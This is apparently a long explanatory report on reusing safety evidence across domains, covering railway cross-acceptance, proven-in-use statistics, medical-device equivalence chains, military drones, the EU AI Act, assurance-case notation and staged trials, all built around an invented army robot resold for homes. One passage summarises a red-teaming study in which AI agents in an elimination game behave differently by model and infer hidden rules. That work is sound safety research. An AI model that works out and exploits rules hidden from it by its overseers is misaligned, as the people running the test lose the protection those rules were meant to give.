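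Abbott Risk Consulting's handbook is less strict on this point. It also allows a comparison between two specific systems, which it describes as current practice.

The company with the invented robot could use this distinction by asking an assessor to accept the sealed circuit board as a generic product, with stated limits on shock, heat and dust, and then making a separate case for the robot in a house. Acceptance of the board would not extend to the navigation software. Engineers in other industries also approve some components before they know the final use.

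The 2007 guide was withdrawn on 24 October 2018, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *CLC/TR 50506-1* (2007), which lists the 2018 edition of EN 50129 as the current document. The seven steps remained in use after that, since Abbott Risk Consulting was still referring readers to the guide in 2022. CENELEC approved the newest edition of EN 50129 in April 2026. National bodies have until 31 May 2027 to adopt it and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, so the two editions will coexist for a while. The new edition adds requirements on qualification tests, software tools and cybersecurity, but keeps the principle that cross-acceptance is for generic products and applications.

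### How well cross-acceptance has worked

Cross-acceptance of railway approvals is "not really" becoming the norm in Europe, according to Rail Engineer's *Cross Acceptance of Systems and Equipment*, which reports on a lecture by the signalling expert Rod Muttram. Railways would seem to be an easy place to reuse approvals, since a train in Spain does much the same job as a train in England.

Bombardier's CityFlo 650, a train control system first developed for Pittsburgh, moved successfully to the Madrid metro with the help of cross-acceptance and periods of shadow running, in which a new system runs alongside the old one without controlling the trains. A later attempt to transfer it to London's sub-surface lines failed. There were doubts about its maturity, and it could not meet specifications that London had inherited from older equipment.

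The Manchester South project shows that a small difference in local practice can matter. Engineers there tried to introduce an Italian interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending two trains into conflict. If it failed, it turned the signals dark, but British practice required them to turn red. Its makers had planned for failure, but the response they chose was wrong for the new railway. A home robot could have the same problem. Stopping when the radio link is lost may be safe for an army robot in an empty field, but it is unsafe for a robot in the only doorway of a burning bedroom.

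Even the successful transfers took more work or money than people had hoped. An American controller used on several British branch lines needed more validation than its buyers had expected. The engineering firm Atkins had better results with another American interlocking, ElectroLogIXS, which was first used in Britain at a large London depot and later on several ordinary lines. Getting it approved required changes to fit British equipment and was not cheap, although Rail Engineer reports that cross-acceptance principles made the process easier.

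Some of the obstacles have little to do with safety. Suppliers are reluctant to share details of their software, and safety assessment firms could lose work if approvals transferred more easily. Some repeated reviews are probably unnecessary. Eress' *Why Cross Acceptance Matters for European Railways* gives the example of an energy meter that is approved in one country but may need another review in the next, although it only supplies data for billing. A refusal to accept an old approval is therefore not always evidence of a real difference in risk. But if an approved signalling system needs months of checking before it can be used in another country, a slogan is very weak evidence that a battlefield robot is safe in a nursery.

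### Proven in use

Two other standards, IEC 61508 for industrial equipment and ISO 26262 for the electronics in cars, allow a company to use operating history in place of some of the evidence that it developed a product properly. Both call this "proven in use". A guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2012) includes a worked example in which engineers define the candidate (the part with the history), analyse what has changed, and set target values for its record.

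The target values depend on how dangerous a failure would be. Let λ be the highest acceptable failure rate and C the confidence an assessor wants that the true rate is lower. If there have been no failures, the required number of hours is

hours = ln(1/(1 − C)) / λ.

At 95% confidence the logarithm is about 3, which gives the rule of three. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which makes the logarithm about 1.2. So for a limit of one failure in 10 million hours, the standard requires 12 million hours without a failure. ISO 26262 has four levels of danger, from A (lowest) to D (highest).

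| ISO 26262 level | Highest failure rate | Failure-free hours required | Compared with the invented robot's 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million hours | 12 million | 1,200 times |
| B and C | 1 in 100 million hours | 120 million | 12,000 times |
| D | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1.2 billion | 120,000 times |

The table shows what engineers mean when they call a part proven. It doesn't prove that the home robot is unsafe, because a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't have to meet a standard for car brakes. The limit for levels B and C matches the one that the earlier calculation gave for failures costing €1 million, so the company would need 120 million hours to show that its robot meets it, even at ISO's more lenient 70% confidence level. At that level, 10,000 hours without a failure support a claim of no more than about one failure in 8,300 hours.

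Carmakers can reach such figures because they sell so many cars. A million cars that each run for 300 hours a year accumulate 1.2 billion hours in four years.

IEC 61508 has its own four levels, called safety integrity levels (SILs), and usually requires 95% confidence. For SIL 2, the second lowest, Analog Devices calculates 30 million failure-free hours, or 46 million at 99% confidence. The same method gives 3 million hours for SIL 1, but Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, give only 300,000. The figures differ because each level covers a range of failure rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and Schäbe and Braband used the highest. Analog Devices suggests using the lowest because a part is only one of several that could make a safety function fail, so it shouldn't use up the whole allowance. The robot's log is too short at either rate.

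### Why the conditions have to match

Schäbe and Braband, who worked for a German testing company and for Siemens, explain why these formulas can apply to software. Software might seem to have no failure rate, because it does not wear out and always produces the same output from the same sequence of inputs.

Software failures can be modelled as random by dividing all possible sequences of inputs into those the software handles correctly and those it gets wrong. In use, inputs arrive more or less at random, and occasionally they form a sequence the software gets wrong. If such sequences are rare and independent of each other, and the mix of inputs stays the same over time, a theorem from probability shows that failures will occur almost exactly like random events with a constant average rate. Engineers can then use the ordinary reliability formulas.

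As with any operational profile, a new mix of inputs can change the rate. Schäbe and Braband draw three requirements from this:

- The surroundings in which the record was earned must be typical of the new use, and the components must be similar. After a bug fix, an assessor should usually treat the component as a different one.
- Somebody must be able to observe every failure, and must record it.
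- Somebody must record all the time in use, including when a unit was out of service or retired.

The rule about bug fixes makes it hard for frequently updated products to qualify. Together, the 100,000 home robots would need about four months to collect the 12 million hours for level A. If the company changed the navigation software every month, no version would collect enough hours. Keeping a known bug to protect the record would be worse still, so proven in use is much better suited to products that have stopped changing than to new AI models.

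The paper also applies the required hours retrospectively to two of the accidents described earlier. It estimates that by the day before the first Therac-25 overdose, the machines had given about 50,000 treatments without a known accident. It generously counts each treatment as an hour of operation, which gives five times the robot's record but only a sixth of the 300,000 hours required for SIL 1. For the guidance unit on Ariane 4, it assumes 116 flights of an hour each, including launches after the Ariane 5 accident. That record would have been far too short even if the trajectory had not changed.

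Salako and colleagues read IEC 61508 as requiring identical conditions, but Analog Devices describes a slightly more flexible rule, under which a company must analyse the effect of any difference between the old and new surroundings. The standard gives no guidance on which differences might matter. Analog Devices suggests temperature, clock speed, the power supply and the spread of inputs. That list is sensible for a microchip, but it does not cover how people behave around a consumer product, such as a child trying to ride on it.

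The article also describes the method's weaknesses. People get used to software glitches and don't report them, especially when the consequences are small. A backup can hide a failure of the main system. Some shipped units may be kept as spares, so multiplying sales by calendar time overestimates the hours of use. And 1,000 units running for 1,000 hours each may not be equivalent to one unit running for a million hours, since parts age.

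Partly for such reasons, some standards call for more evidence than operating hours. For its two highest safety levels, the 2003 edition of EN 50129 recommended 1 million hours of operation, at least two years of experience with different equipment, a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. By the rule of three, 1 million hours without a failure support a limit of about three failures per million hours. That is hundreds of times too weak for the highest level, so the hours could only have supplemented the other evidence. Under IEC 61508, too, a part with a good operating history still goes through verification and validation with the rest of the new system.

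### Substantial equivalence and its long chains

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market because they resemble an older device. The maker notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and names a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The FDA clears the new device if it is substantially equivalent to the predicate, which requires the two to have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. Makers who use this route can usually avoid the clinical trials that the FDA expects for high-risk devices.

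This is a reasonable way to assess a thermometer in a new casing, but the new device can then serve as the predicate for the next one, and so on. Each difference may be small enough to pass, but the last device in a long chain can still be much less safe than the first. If, hypothetically, each generation failed 5% more often than its predicate, a difference too small to notice, the failure rate after 20 generations would be 1.05^20, or about 2.7 times the original.

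The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal rubs against metal, on the basis of its similarity to devices already on the market. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of comparisons behind the hip through 95 different devices over more than five decades. The Institute of Medicine had reviewed the clearance process at the FDA's request and recommended in 2011 that the agency replace it, but the FDA kept it. Critics have shown that the comparison can go badly wrong, though a few bad implants aren't enough to establish how often it does.

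The hypothetical robot would fail the first condition, because reconnaissance and cleaning a kitchen are different intended uses. For its successors, the greater danger is the chain of comparisons. A company that compared each software update only with the previous one could accept every update and, after 20 of them, be selling a much worse robot.

### Military aircraft under civil rules

Aviation is the best example of how a civilian authority treats a military record, because military and civil aircraft share the same airspace. In the United States, an aircraft that the armed forces have accepted can get a civil certificate in the restricted category once it has been modified for a special purpose. Former army helicopters fight forest fires under this rule. The owner doesn't have to show that the helicopter meets the full civil design standards, because the authority gives credit for military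 acceptance. But the owner may not carry paying passengers and normally may not fly over densely populated areas. The credit therefore applies to work that keeps the aircraft away from the public, whereas the seller of a home robot wants approval for use close to people.

Germany's Euro Hawk programme shows the risk of leaving civil rules unsettled for too long. Germany ordered the surveillance drone, which was derived from the American Global Hawk, and cancelled the programme in May 2013 after spending more than €500 million. The defence ministry expected certification for flights in European airspace to cost roughly as much again, though the manufacturers disputed this. Certification was difficult partly because the drone had no automatic system for avoiding other aircraft and the German authorities lacked technical documents they needed from the United States.

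The Global Hawk family had a substantial record, passing 100,000 flight hours in September 2013, months after the cancellation. But the US Air Force generally kept its drones apart from civil traffic, so those hours provided very little evidence of how the aircraft would behave near an airliner, which the Germans needed to know.

General Atomics designed the MQ-9B, the drone that Britain's Royal Air Force calls the Protector, to meet NATO's airworthiness standard for large drones, and added features such as lightning protection. At one stage it called the project the "Certifiable Predator B". The company did not rely on the record of the Reaper, an older relative that had flown for years over Afghanistan and Iraq. Britain's Military Aviation Authority gave the Protector a type certificate in 2025. The authority assessed the aircraft with flights over populated areas in mind, but the certificate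 is a military one, so this isn't quite a case of a civil regulator accepting a military product.

The Reaper's history was no doubt useful to the engineers, who learned from it which parts broke. They used it to design the new aircraft, then produced new evidence that it was safe. A maker of home robots could use an army's experience in the same way.

### Military AI under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they create. Article 2(3) excludes systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* works through what happens when the purpose changes:

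- If somebody uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever uses it that way should make sure it complies.
- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the company is responsible for compliance.
- If an army uses a system that was sold for civilian purposes, the Act doesn't apply to that use.

So whether the Act applies depends on a system's current purpose, and past military use neither exempts the system nor counts in its favor. The navigation software in the hypothetical home robot would come under the Act from the day the robot went on sale.

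An AI system can come under the Act and have few duties, because the demanding ones, such as risk management and rules about training data, are for "high-risk" systems. AI in a household product generally counts as high-risk only if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and EU law also requires an outside body to check that product before sale. Many household appliances need no such check because their makers may declare compliance themselves.

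The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2025.

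Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, interviewed several critics who think that military AI can still enter civilian use without proper checks. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that a check at the point of civilian sale comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Frank Slijper of the peace organisation PAX fears that systems trained under military conditions will not meet civilian standards. Their training data may be classified, for instance, or biased towards the operations it came from.

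Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems are already subject to procurement, certification and operating standards that are mandatory in practice. This fairly answers anyone who thinks armies buy AI without rules, but it doesn't help much with Ajanovic's problem, because military standards serve military purposes and a civilian regulator may not be allowed to see the results.

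Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, also says that the Act doesn't explicitly address systems with both military and civilian uses. This seems too strong, since recital 24 covers systems sold for both. Enforcement is the more convincing worry. According to Besliu, no EU institution has the authority to track AI systems after a project funded by the European Defence Fund ends. The Act may therefore apply to a system that nobody has noticed was repurposed.

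If the company in the example had to show where its training data came from, and the army refused to release the recordings, the company would have to retrain the software on data it can document. The military record would then belong to an earlier version of the software.

### Product safety and advertising

The most important rules for a home robot today are mostly older than the AI Act and do not concern military use. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, and the assessment must consider vulnerable people such as children. A toddler trying to ride the robot is reasonably foreseeable, whether or not anything similar happened in military use. Other EU laws cover electrical safety and radio equipment. New machinery rules are due to apply from January 2027, but they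 exclude many household appliances.

A robot maker usually shows that its product is safe by following a technical standard, but it still has to check that the standard covers what the robot does. IEC 60335-2-2 covers vacuum cleaners, so it won't help much with a robot that climbs stairs and hands a child a glass. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile ones that fetch and carry.

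In the United States, most household products need no government approval before they go on sale. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission promptly if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. A product may therefore be sold as "battle-tested" before any regulator has looked at the claim.

The claim is subject to advertising law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, including implied ones, before making them. "Built tough" is probably too vague to test, but "Used by the army on 10,000 missions" is a factual claim that the company's log may support. If the advertisement also shows a crawling baby, a reasonable parent may take it to mean that the army's experience shows the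 robot is safe around babies, and the company would need evidence for that too.

The FTC has dealt with an AI product whose evidence came from the wrong domain. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the agency alleged that the company had trained the underlying model only to classify academic writing, and that independent tests on general text had found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. Workado settled, and the order prohibits it from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. A robot maker that cites an army's results to sell to families should expect similar scrutiny of where those results came from.

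## Reusing an assurance case in a new domain

Some of the army's evidence may still be useful in a home, even if the record as a whole is not. To find it, the company's engineers have to compare each part of the army's assurance case with conditions in a house, then build a new case from the parts that still hold. The three-line case given earlier is too simple for this because it makes a single claim about the whole robot. A full case breaks that claim into many smaller ones and records what each depends on.

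### Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw assurance cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The table shows its main elements, with examples from the invented army robot.

| Element | Shape | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false | The robot does not drive into people |
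| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way smaller goals add up to a larger one | Argue separately about detecting a person and about stopping in time |
| Solution | Circle | Evidence | A report on 1,000 test runs towards a dummy |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The setting or definition that a goal refers to | One-hour missions on open ground |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Something the argument relies on without proving it | A trained soldier can always see the robot |

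One kind of arrow links a goal to the strategies, smaller goals and solutions that support it, and another links the goal to its context and assumptions.

When a product moves to a new setting, its engineers should start with the context and assumptions in its assurance case. The home robot has no soldier, so they cross out the last example in the table and follow the arrows back to every goal that relied on it. Those goals have lost some of their support, which the engineers need to replace.

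The diagram helps engineers check only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. If the testers ran every trial in daylight and nobody recorded it, the engineers can't tell from the diagram that the system is untested in dark hallways. The argument in a tidy diagram can also be weak, since the same symbol, a circle, is used for both weak and strong evidence.

### Modules and the contracts between them

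The case for a whole car or train is too big for one diagram, so engineers divide it into modules, such as one for the brakes and one for the battery. A goal in one module often depends on a goal in another, and a contract records what each side needs from the other. *Facilitating Reuse of Safety Case Artefacts Using Safety Contracts* (Šljivo, 2015) defines a component's contract as an assumption A about the component's surroundings, paired with a guarantee G of how the component will behave as long as A is true.

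Let E be the conditions in the new setting, and R what the rest of the new system needs from the component. The old contract is enough if

E implies A, and G implies R.

Suppose the contract for the robot's brakes assumes a dry floor and guarantees a stop within 10 centimetres. Some kitchen floors are wet, so E does not imply A. If the home robot's drop sensor detects a staircase only 6 centimetres before the wheels reach it, the robot could fall even though its brakes work as guaranteed, so G does not imply R.

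When a contract's assumption A is false, nobody has broken the contract, but it no longer guarantees anything. Šljivo mentions the loss of Ariane 5 as an example of unsystematic reuse. A contract for the rocket's guidance software could have stated the range of horizontal velocity the software assumed, but somebody would still have had to compare that range with Ariane 5's trajectory.

Šljivo also distinguishes strong contracts from weak ones. A strong contract has to hold in every system that uses the component, while a weak one applies only where some extra assumptions are true. The maker of the brakes might use a strong contract to guarantee that they engage whenever the power fails, and a weak contract to guarantee the 10-centimetre stop on dry floors. A buyer with a wet floor could still rely on the first guarantee but not the second.

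A complete set of contracts still doesn't prove that the robot is safe, because safety also depends on how its parts interact, and they can interact in ways nobody expected. The new case needs its own argument about those interactions.

### The car industry's safety element out of context

Suppliers of car parts often develop a part before they know which cars will use it. ISO 26262 allows this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down the conditions it expects, then develops and tests the part for them. Ruiz López writes in *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems* that the evaluation is complete only after somebody compares those assumed conditions with the actual ones in a particular vehicle.

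One of her case studies concerns an electronic parking lock, which keeps a parked car from rolling away. In an invented example, the supplier assumes that the car weighs at most two tonnes and parks on slopes of no more than 20%. A company that wants to put the lock in a three-tonne van can't rely on the supplier's tests, so it has to get new evidence for the heavier load or choose a stronger lock.

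Planning for reuse makes a part more expensive to develop, and the supplier recovers the cost only if enough customers use the part. Reusing a part not designed for reuse is cheaper at first, but Šljivo warns that this has proved dangerous. ISO 26262 has separate requirements for qualifying such parts.

The invented robot's navigation software is in this second group. Its developers knew that it would run on an army robot, so they had no reason to record the assumption that no toddlers would be around. The company now has to use old designs, test plans and interviews to work out what the developers took for granted, and it will probably miss something.

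### Sorting the robot's claims

The next table sorts eight claims that the home robot's case might need. "Reusable after a check" means the old evidence counts if a stated condition is true. All the details are invented.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit board survives drops, heat and fine dust | Reusable | The board is identical, and a house is milder on all three scales |
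| The motors last for 2,000 hours | Reusable after a check | They carry less weight at home but start and stop more often |
| The battery does not catch fire while charging | Reusable after a check | The cells are the same, but the charger is new and no mechanic inspects them |
| The route planner never plots a path through an obstacle on its map | Reusable after a check | A mathematical proof still covers the unchanged code if distances and speeds at home stay within its limits |
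| The sensors detect solid obstacles in time to stop | Reusable after a check | The sensors are the same but sit closer to the floor; glass and cables need new tests |
| An operator can stop the robot within a second | To be made anew | Nobody at home is watching with a hand on the button |
| The robot does not injure children | To be made anew | The army had no reason to test this, and its log says almost nothing about it |
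| Strangers cannot see the robot's video | To be made anew | The army used a closed network, while the home robot connects to a server on the internet |

A check may find that the old evidence does not cover the new use. Suppose the army tested the motors for 2,000 hours at 20 starts an hour, or 40,000 starts in all. A home robot that runs for an hour a day would take more than five years to reach 2,000 hours. But if it starts 100 times an hour as it moves around chair legs, it would pass 40,000 starts in just over a year. The company would then need a new endurance test.

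Splitting a claim can make part of it reusable in a new domain. The operator's stop depends on both a soldier who notices trouble and a circuit that cuts the power. The new domain has no soldier, but the evidence that the circuit works could still support a claim about a drop sensor wired to that circuit.

Five of the eight claims may carry over to the new domain, but they probably represent less than five-eighths of the safety work. The three new claims cover some of the worst harms in a house and will probably take the most effort.

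To rebuild the case, the engineers write a new top goal for the home and list what could go wrong there. They then attach old modules wherever the contracts fit. In GSN, engineers mark a goal that has no support yet with a small diamond, so an assessor can see that the claim about children is still unsupported.

### A railway computer in an aircraft

Companies have a strong financial reason to reuse assurance evidence. Šljivo cites an estimate that certification accounts for 25–75% of the cost of developing a safety-critical system. But each industry has written its own standards. EXCROSS's *Certification* (2014), a booklet on European transport research, compares these standards to the Tower of Babel and notes that no European or international body certified products across modes of transport.

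Two European research projects tried to make reuse easier. OPENCOSS, which covered railways, aviation and cars, planned a shared certification language and open-source tools for managing evidence, according to CORDIS's *Open Platform for EvolutioNary Certification Of Safety-critical Systems*. SafeCer worked on certifying systems built from reusable components and helped fund Šljivo's work on contracts. A later phase added reuse across sectors to its aims, according to ARTEMIS's *Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems with Reusable Components*.

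The most detailed test came from OPENCOSS. Ruiz, Larrucea and colleagues (2015), in *An Industrial Experience in Cross Domain Assurance Projects*, took a computing unit and its operating system from the railways and prepared the documents needed to use them in aviation. The team, which included engineers from Thales Avionics, worked in four steps:

1. Describe the railway software standard, EN 50128, and the aviation one, DO-178C, in the same format.
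2. Compare them item by item and mark each pair as a full match, a partial match or no match.
3. Combine the results into a single set of requirements that shows where meeting one standard counts towards the other.
4. List the work that is still missing for aviation.

About 28% of the items matched fully, 53% matched partly and 19% had no equivalent. The railway standard's rules on roles and responsibilities, for example, had no counterpart in aviation. Shared terms could also differ in meaning. In aviation, validation applies to the whole aircraft or system, and a different standard covers it. Aviation also required evidence of how developers had controlled their process, such as the conditions for moving from one stage of work to the next.

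The team reports effort savings of about 27% and, with its own method, 54.4%, but doesn't clearly explain what either figure is a percentage of. The method could reduce only 41.5% of the assurance work, so 54.4% can hardly be a share of all the work. If it is a share of that 41.5%, the overall saving was about 23%. The method's developers took these measurements themselves on one project, and they measured effort rather than safety.

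In a longer paper on the same transfer from railways to aviation, *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains*, Ruiz, Juez Uriagereka and colleagues (2017) conclude that the method can reduce the cost of certification. They also note that practitioners had no guidance on this kind of reuse, despite industry demand for it.

Researchers in Berlin and the software company OpenSynergy were more optimistic. According to eeNews Europe's *DO-178 software reuse in the ISO 26262 domain reduces cost*, they concluded that almost all the documents and other products of aviation software development could be reused for cars. This may not contradict the 28% figure, since a document can be useful under a second standard even if the two standards' requirements match only partly. But OpenSynergy had an interest in the conclusion it helped to produce.

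The most successful candidates for reuse are software tools and computing platforms. SafeCer's studies across sectors concentrated on the tools that engineers use to build software, such as compilers, and the team in the OPENCOSS test chose a computing platform. *Compositional architectures and certifications in certMILS* describes another certified platform, which its developers used in electricity grids, railways and a subway. A compiler does the same job whether the finished program will run in a train or a plane, and passengers never interact with it. The invented robot's operating system might transfer in the same way, but the robot's behaviour around people is much less likely to.

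Railways are still working out how to reuse assurance cases within their own industry. *Summary of findings and recommendations from study on modular certification and homologation* (Europe's Rail, 2026) examines how to certify a computing platform so that railways can update its hardware and software separately.

### Why similar integrity levels are not equivalent

Most safety standards sort functions into levels, with stricter development rules for more dangerous functions. These levels don't translate directly between standards, so a seller can't replace this comparison by pointing to the level on a certificate.

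| Scheme | Industry | Least to most strict | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Industrial equipment and railways | 1 to 4 | How rarely the safety function may fail |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | Cars | A to D | Severity of injury, how often the situation arises, and whether people can avoid the harm |
| DO-178C software level | Aircraft | E to A | Severity of the effect on the aircraft and the people in it |

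The most obvious mistake is to match levels by name, since "level A" is the lowest in a car and the highest in an aircraft. Renaming the levels wouldn't make them equivalent, because each scheme uses different information. Ruiz and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that found the standards share the same basic ideas about risk and differ mainly on how much risk is acceptable.

The car industry's levels also depend on supervision. ISO 26262 scores severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 (easy for people to control) to 3 (hard). The standard gives the level in a table, but adding the three scores produces the same answer: a total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A.

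When a failure could kill (3) in a situation that arises all the time (4), the required level depends on how many drivers could keep control. If almost all could (1), the total is 8 and the part needs only level B. If hardly any could (3), the total is 10 and it needs level D. ISO 26262 doesn't cover home robots, but the same reasoning applies to them. A part that earned a modest level because a trained person could step in may need a much stricter one where no such person is present, even if the part and the possible injury are the same.

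### Safety-case templates for AI

AI developers have started to write safety cases too, and several research groups have proposed reusable forms for them. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a review of 112 studies to design templates, which are outlines of a case with blanks for the claims, arguments and evidence. They also offer patterns, which are smaller pieces of reasoning for recurring problems, such as what to do when a model changes after approval.

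Lee and colleagues explain why a developer can't simply copy an old AI safety case. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they can't list its behaviour in advance as an engineer can for a brake. A company that builds an app on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to state the conditions under which it holds, and developers to renew the evidence as the system changes.

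One of their patterns deals with tasks that have no agreed right answer, where developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than whatever people used before. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may ever have certified the older system. In that case, the argument shows only that risk hasn't increased, and if the old system was dangerous, the new one may be too.

A template can help a developer remember to ask about updates or data protection, but it doesn't contain the answers. Two companies could fill in the same template, one with thorough tests and the other with a few demonstrations, and produce cases that look much alike.

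Test procedures may be more useful to share than results. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had groups of three AI agents play a game in which they had to pool enough resources to reach a shared target. The game had five versions, which differed only in what happened when the agents fell short. In one version, the richest agent was eliminated after each failed round. In another, no one was eliminated after a failed round, but all three agents were eliminated at the end if they still had not reached the target. Chen tested seven models in 228 situations, over 33,924 games.

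| Average share of agents eliminated | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the richest | 9% | 58% |
| All or nothing | 41% | 0% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. A company that chose the safest rule by testing Gemini and then switched to Claude Haiku would have ended up with the worst one. Chen concludes that "the procedure itself" transfers to a new deployment but the benchmark's numbers don't, so somebody has to run the procedure again.

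The game is very simple, and its agents don't communicate, so nobody should expect the same percentages in real work. It still shows that a safety result can reverse when only the model changes.

The company with the home robot could reuse the army's tests in the same way. It could put dummies in the robot's path in furnished rooms, repeat each run many times and count the collisions. But it would also have to adapt the procedure, because a test that uses only standing, adult-sized dummies would not show whether the robot detects a crawling baby, even in a nursery.

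### False assumptions in a copied argument

Reuse can make a product safer as well as cheaper. An old case records hazards that engineers may have discovered only after something went wrong. An assessor who doesn't have to recheck reused parts, such as a circuit board, also has more time to examine new hazards, such as stairs. Ruiz López reports that off-the-shelf components in aviation have caused relatively few problems, though they are difficult and expensive to certify.

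A copied argument can look complete even when one of its assumptions is false in the new domain. Suppose the army's case includes the claim that "the sensors detect people in time to stop", supported by a genuine report of 1,000 successful runs. Both the claim and the report can be copied unchanged into the case for a home robot. But "people" in the army's tests meant standing adults, so the report doesn't show that the sensors would detect a baby on the floor of a house.

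The more unwritten assumptions an assurance case relies on, the more likely it is that at least one will be false in a new domain. As an invented example, suppose a copied case relies on 40 such assumptions, and each has a 98% chance of still being true in a house. If they are independent, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the case is more likely than not to contain a false one.

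One defence is to record doubts in the case itself. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, and Chen's safety-case template has a place for them. A defeater can challenge the claim, the evidence, or the step from one to the other. For the claim about detecting people, the home robot's case might include these:

| Doubt | What it challenges | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors may look over the top of a crawling baby | The claim | Run tests with baby-sized dummies on the floor |
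| The testers may have missed some light contacts | The evidence | Have an outside laboratory review the videos |
| The dummies stood still, but children run | The step from evidence to claim | Run tests with moving dummies |

In Chen's experiments with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of one-round games when the agents were told that the poorest would lose, and in 22% when they weren't told who would lose. Hiding this information gave less protection over three rounds, where the figure rose to 65%, because the agents often worked out the rule by watching who was eliminated. Chen therefore accepts this protection in a safety case only together with continued monitoring.

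Recording doubts works only if somebody has to answer them. The company should let engineers close a doubt only with evidence or a stated reason, and should ask people who don't benefit from the launch to add doubts of their own. Parents and paediatric nurses may think of dangers that robot engineers overlook. The list will still miss any assumption that nobody has thought to question, and if it gets very long, people can start filling it in without thinking. But if the doubt about crawling babies is still open when the company wants to start selling, an assessor can see it and refuse to accept the claim.

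## Filling the gaps with new tests and a staged release

The company needs new evidence to settle the doubt about crawling babies and to back every other claim that the army's log can't support. Some of it can come from a laboratory and some from trial homes. The rest can come only from customers, so the company also has to decide how many customers to start with.

### Choosing the tests

The company should first test the situations it has the least data on, even if others are easier to test. All the details below are invented.

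| Gap in the evidence | Test | Reason for this kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler on the stairs | Move toddler-sized dummies towards the robot at the top of a staircase | The situation is too rare and too dangerous to wait for |
| Near untrained people | Run the robot in homes while a trained supervisor holds a stop button | Dummies don't grab, chase or sit on a robot |
| Doorways | Ordinary use in trial homes | Doorways make up half of home use, so data accumulates quickly |
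| Strangers seeing the video | Pay security experts to attack the server | A trial that nobody attacked says nothing about an attack |

Suppose the company wants fewer than 0.0001 harmful failures an hour overall, and allots a tenth of that to failures involving toddlers on the stairs. This situation takes up 1% of home use, so the robot may fail at most 0.001 times per hour spent in it. By the rule of three, the company needs 3,000 hours in this situation without a failure. Gathering those in ordinary homes would take 300,000 hours of use, but ten test rigs with toddler dummies, running day and night, could do it in under two weeks. How far the result applies to homes would depend on how closely the dummies match real toddlers.

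### How long a trial has to last

To test whether the robot meets the overall limit, the company can run it in trial homes and count harmful failures. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 0.0001 harmful failures an hour with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without one, or 100 homes each running the robot an hour a day for 300 days.

One failure doesn't have to end the trial, but the trial must then run longer. If a robot with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have x failures on average, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−x)(1 + x). This falls to 5% when x is about 4.74, so the trial needs about 47,000 hours, or 474 days in the same 100 homes. With two failures, it needs about 63,000 hours.

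The company should choose the length of the trial in advance. If it plans for 30,000 hours and extends the trial to 47,000 only when a failure occurs, a robot exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, passing a test at 95% confidence doesn't mean the robot has a 95% probability of being good enough. A good robot can also fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 hours without a failure, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance.

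A bad robot would be exposed much sooner. The earlier estimate for the unsupervised home robot was 0.0065 harmful failures an hour, or about one every 150 hours. With 100 robots running for an hour a day, the company should expect the first failure on the second day.

Even with a pass, the full fleet could still have up to 3,650 harmful failures a year. That may be acceptable for broken crockery but not for injuries, which need their own limit and other evidence. The army's log would hardly shorten the trial, since it was equivalent to only about 17 hours in houses.

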